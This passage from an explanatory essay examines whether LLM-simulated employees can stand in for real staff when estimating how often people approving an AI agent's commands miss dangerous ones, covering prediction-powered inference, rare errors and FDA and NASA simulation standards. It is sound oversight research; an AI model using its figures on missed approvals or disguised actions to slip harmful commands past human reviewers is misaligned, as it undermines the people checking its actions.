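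One condition is that the model's training data contain none of the scenarios the team wants to draw conclusions about. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so a team can usually be sure of this only if the scenarios are newer than the model.

The simulation's errors must also not distort the quantity the team is estimating, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose 14% of real employees refuse a dangerous command, whether or not they have experience with the command line. Simulated employees refuse 19% of the time if their role prompt mentions experience and 9% if it doesn't. If half of them have experience, the simulated average is also 14%, but the team would wrongly conclude that experience doubles the refusal rate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on its labels was biased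 by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A team that knew its simulation met this condition for a new prompt would already know how people respond to that prompt, and wouldn't need the simulation.

Even a model that agrees closely with people can produce false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, studied models that grade work in place of human raters. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when model and human scores agreed almost perfectly. In one demonstration, a model judge in "substantial agreement" with people produced a finding that looked highly significant but was false. Grading is a different task from simulating an employee, but the statistical mistake is the same.

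Validating first can work if the team defines in advance every case it wants to draw conclusions about. For example, it could list all 2,000 combinations of its commands, prompt wordings and session lengths, pick 200 at random, and test those on people. The results would show how accurate the simulation is across the whole list, even if the model had memorised some of the cases, but not how accurate it is for prompts written later.

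### Simulating first and testing on people afterwards

Running simulations before a human study carries less risk, because the team doesn't treat the simulated result as evidence about people. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants to find badly worded questions before a study begins. Fifty simulated participants with different backgrounds answer a draft questionnaire, and a second model checks their reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently from one another. The simulated participants needn't be realistic, because a question that people could read in four incompatible ways is badly worded even if a model came up with the readings. Hazra and colleagues report that this method produced more new criticisms, and better ones, than pilot studies with people, at a similar or lower cost.

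An approval prompt could benefit in the same way. If one simulated employee takes "remove stale records" to mean clearing a temporary list and another takes it to mean deleting former customers, the team should reword the prompt. But this method can't identify employees who never read the prompt.

Using a simulation to choose between prompts is riskier. Hullman and colleagues point out that many effects in behavioural research are small, so even a slight bias in the simulation can produce false leads. In one set of experiments they cite, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two they missed were among the smaller ones.

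The human trial afterwards catches only some of these mistakes. If simulated employees respond to a useless warning, the trial with 200 people will show that it is useless. But if simulated employees ignore a useful warning, the team drops it and no real employee sees it. Including a few randomly chosen rejected warnings in the human trial would show how often this happens.

### Correcting the simulated average

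Statistical calibration uses the simulation and the human trial together. In the version called prediction-powered inference, a case is one employee facing one command at one point in a session. Let *f* be 1 if the simulated employee approves and 0 if she refuses, and let *Y* be the real employee's response to the same case. The team has *f* for a large number of cases, *N*, and both *f* and *Y* for a smaller number, *n*. The estimated human approval rate is

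(average of *f* over *N* cases) + (average of *Y* − *f* over *n* cases)

If the simulated employees refuse too often, the first term is too low, but the second term offsets this error on average. The expected value is E[*f*] + E[*Y*] − E[*f*] = E[*Y*], so the estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is.

Suppose simulated employees approve 60% of dangerous commands across 10,000 cases. In the 200 cases that real employees also see, the simulated employees approve 57% and the real ones 86%. Adding this 29-percentage-point difference to the 60% gives a corrected estimate of 89%.

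Rearranging the sum makes it clearer what the simulation contributes:

86% + (60% − 57%) = 89%

The human trial alone gives 86%. The simulation adds only evidence that the 200 cases may have been slightly easier to refuse than the rest, since simulated employees approved fewer of them.

That information may not deserve full weight. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for the best weight. When *N* is very large, the best weight is the covariance of *Y* and *f* divided by the variance of *f*. If it were ¼ in this example, the estimate would be 86% + ¼ × 3% = 86.75%. Full weight would make the result about as imprecise as one from a trial with 99 people and no simulation, because the simulation would add more noise than it removed.

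### How many people a simulation is worth

With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the human-only estimate multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between human and simulated responses to the same cases. The human trial is then as precise as a larger trial without the simulation, with an effective size of

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

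For 200 employees, this gives:

| Correlation *r* | Effective number of employees |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A simulation therefore has to predict individual responses very well before it can replace many people. So far, gains have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of a human sample from 10,000 to at most 11,275. By the same formula, adjusted for the finite simulated sample, this implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. In another study they describe, simulation raised the effective size of a sample of 100 human survey responses by up to 14%.

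The kind of trial probably matters as much as the choice of model. If all 200 employees see the same command, the simulation can help only by predicting which people will approve it. In Ahn and colleagues' survey data, GPT-4.1 explained at most 4.4% of the variation between people. At that level, adding the simulation would make a trial of 200 people about as precise as one of 209 at most. If the employees see many different commands, the simulation can also help by predicting which commands fool people, and the correlation between simulated and human responses could be much higher.

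The team has to estimate the best weight from the same small human sample, and a poor estimate can make the result worse than using the human data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that avoiding this with normally distributed data requires an *r* above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.24 for 20.

Using the same people to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make that margin too narrow. Splitting the human sample avoids this, but raises the threshold for 20 people to about 0.35. Yes-or-no responses need a different calculation, but for them too, a simulation helps least reliably when there are very few human responses to correct it.

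Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb for AI judges, Arawjo considers an *r*² of at least 0.4 worthwhile and anything below 0.2 too poor to use. The moral-dilemma study has an *r*² of about 0.12.

Even a valid correction may not be worth making. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate a simulation's bias would do just as well using those data alone. In the approval example, adding the simulation with a weight of ¼ reduces the human trial's margin of error from about 4.8 percentage points to about 4.5.

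### Whose behaviour the correction captures

The correction assumes that the 200 cases are a random sample of the cases the company cares about, with the same mix of people, commands and working conditions. If the cases come from 200 volunteers on a quiet afternoon, the corrected simulation estimates how volunteers behave in those conditions. Likewise, a simulation corrected with Anthropic's data would give an approval rate for paid testers, not for ordinary staff, and more simulated runs wouldn't reveal the difference.

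The team can adjust for recorded differences between the sample and the workforce, for example by giving more weight to accountants if too few took part. But reweighting can't correct for a condition that is missing altogether. If nobody in the trial was working to a deadline, the team can't use the data to estimate how deadlines affect approvals.

The human responses also have to be independent of the simulation. If a team rewrites its role prompt until the simulated employees match the 200 real ones, it needs responses from other people to estimate the correction. Twenty employees who each see ten commands also provide less information than 200 who each see one, because one careless employee affects ten responses.

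The correction applies only to the quantity the team measured, so correcting the average miss rate doesn't correct the estimated chance that two reviewers miss the same command. To correct that estimate, the team would need pairs of real employees to review the same commands. If both reviewers in a pair miss a command 3.6% of the time, as in the invented example with disguised actions, 200 pairs would produce only about seven joint misses.

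Comparing two prompts requires human responses to both, because simulated employees may be too cautious under one prompt but not the other. Chen and colleagues' two-group formula corrects each group with its own human data.

Some teams will still want to compare prompts using only simulated employees, after a pilot to estimate the bias. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends stopping if the estimated bias is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, because no number of simulated responses would then be enough. For example, if a simulation overstates the benefit of a warning by six percentage points, it can't reliably detect a benefit of five points.

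### Errors too rare to appear in the human trial

Calibration works best for common errors. If 86% of employees approve a dangerous command, a trial with 200 people will include about 172 approvals and 28 refusals, enough to show where the simulated employees differ from real ones. If a better prompt reduces the true approval rate to 1 in 1,000, there is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 employees approves.

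In that case, every human response is a refusal, so the estimated covariance between human and simulated responses is zero. This makes the weight on the simulation zero and the estimated error rate 0%. The usual formula also gives a margin of error of zero, although the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the error rate.

Giving the simulation full weight doesn't help. If the simulated employees also refuse all 200 commands, the correction is zero and the team is left with the uncorrected simulated rate. In most of the remaining 18% of trials, exactly one real employee approves, so the human estimate is 0.5%, five times the true rate.

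The correlation also tends to be lower when errors are rare. Suppose simulated employees approve half of the dangerous commands that real employees approve, and 1% of those that real employees refuse. Chen and colleagues' formulas for yes-or-no outcomes show what happens as the human error rate falls:

| Human error rate | Correlation *r* | Effective number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 327 |
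| 0.1% | 0.15 | 205 |

The simulated employees are equally good at recognising human errors in both rows. But when real errors are very rare, nearly all the simulated errors are false alarms.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows the same problem for the full-weight version of the correction. If half of human responses are errors, the simulation helps as long as it gets fewer than 25% of cases wrong. If one in ten is an error, the limit is about 9.5%. Extending the calculation to one error in 1,000 gives a limit of about 0.1%. A simulated employee who refuses everything would also be wrong in about 0.1% of cases, without revealing anything about which commands are risky.

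Better statistical methods haven't removed this difficulty. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that, with few human labels, its confidence intervals for a rare event contained the true value far less often than they should have.

The team can get more from its 200 employees by using the simulation to choose which commands to show them. Suppose simulated errors are concentrated in 2% of the dangerous commands, and 90% of real errors fall there too. Real employees would then approve 4.5% of the commands in this group, so 200 trials would produce about nine errors. Some calibration methods allow this uneven sampling, as long as the team knows how likely it was to select each command and weights the results accordingly.

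But the team doesn't know that 90% of real errors are in that group. On the other 98% of commands, people could make errors that no simulated employee makes. Only human trials can rule these out, and it takes about 3,000 trials to show that their rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### What engineers require of a simulation

Engineers often use simulations as safety evidence, including for events they can't easily stage, and have written standards for judging the simulations. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one such standard, V&V 40, for medical device simulations in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

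Presenting this guidance in an FDA webinar of the same title, Pathmanathan (2024) explains that a manufacturer starts with a specific question about the real world, such as whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load that doctors expect. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then describes the context of use, meaning what the simulation covers and what role its results play in answering the question.

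The next step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and causes harm. This risk depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher risk requires more rigorous evidence. In laboratory tests of an implant, for example, the levels of rigour range from testing a single sample to testing enough samples to draw statistical conclusions.

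The manufacturer explains in advance why the planned evidence would be adequate, and judges afterwards whether it was. The guidance doesn't set a required level of accuracy for simulations, which depends on the case. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency before they start.

This guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms, not pure machine learning. However, FDA carried the main ideas over to AI in a draft for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft is non-binding and doesn't deal with simulated people, but two of its examples show how the assessment works:

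- An AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The decision relies entirely on the model and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high.
- An AI model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the decision relies less on the model, so the risk is medium.

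NASA takes a similar approach to simulations that inform critical decisions. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires each programme to define its acceptance criteria, which a separate technical authority within NASA must approve. Steele (2016) wrote in the abstract of the previous edition that its main purpose was to reduce the risk of decisions influenced by simulations by making sure that decision-makers learn how credible the results are. According to ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, the current edition requires teams to rate the credibility of a simulation's capability and its results from 0 to 4. ESRD describes these as ratings of how mature a process is, so a 4 doesn't mean that a result is within a known distance of the truth.

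### One simulated approver under these rules

Suppose the company blocks its AI agent from sending files to outside servers. It wants to remove the block and have accounts staff approve each transfer instead. Its only evidence that this is safe comes from a simulation in which the approver refuses 97% of transfers containing customer records.

The question would be something like "Do our accounts staff refuse at least 95% of such transfers during ordinary work?" The context of use would specify the model version, the role prompt and the program that stores the approver's memory, and state that no other evidence exists. The model risk is high because the decision relies entirely on the simulation and nobody can get leaked records back.

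At that level of risk, the team would need strong evidence of two kinds. One comes from verification, which means checking whether the software does what its designers intended, and requires no human data. The team would check that the full command appears on the approver's simulated screen and that her memory keeps the earlier approvals it should.

Validation asks whether the simulation matches the real world. Here the team could define levels of rigour like those for implant tests:

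1. Colleagues read transcripts and find them believable.
2. The team compares the approver with a few volunteers who know that they are in a test.
3. The team compares her with a random sample of accounts staff who meet a harmless imitation of a dangerous transfer during normal work, without warning.

A high-risk use calls for the third level. Anthropic's study came fairly close to it, although paid testers stood in for ordinary staff.

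Engineers use "calibration" to mean adjusting a simulation until it fits known data, which differs from the statistical correction described above. Validating the simulation then requires other data. The moderator in *TEAM-SimHRA* was therefore at best a form of calibration in this engineering sense.

The company can lower the risk by also testing 200 real employees, so that the decision relies less on the simulated approver, as with the measured vials, or by keeping an automatic block on the most sensitive files, so that a wrong decision does less harm. With either step, weaker evidence for the simulation would be enough. Following NASA's example, someone outside the team should approve the 95% target before anyone sees the results, because a team that has already seen 97% will find it easy to argue that 95% is good enough.

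Simulated people are harder to validate than implants, however. An implant made of the same metal will follow the same mechanics next year, so engineers have some reason to trust a validated simulation under untested loads. The team has no comparable theory of how people approve commands, from which it could judge how far to trust its simulation beyond the human data.

The closest medical parallel is a virtual cohort, a set of simulated patients who represent the people a device is meant for. The FDA guidance lets manufacturers compare the cohort as a whole with a population of real patients, without validating each simulated patient. Comparing simulated employees with real staff in the same way could reveal a wrong average or too little variation, but it wouldn't show whether the two groups approve transfers for the same reasons.

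Validation can also go out of date. FDA's draft warns that an AI model's performance may change over time or when its inputs differ from its training data. If the company switches its simulated approver to a newer model, the old correction no longer applies. The team can run the new model on the same 200 cases and calculate a new correction from the existing human responses, provided those responses weren't in the new model's training data. If the staff's behavior changes, for example after a security course or six months of harmless prompts, the team has to test people again.
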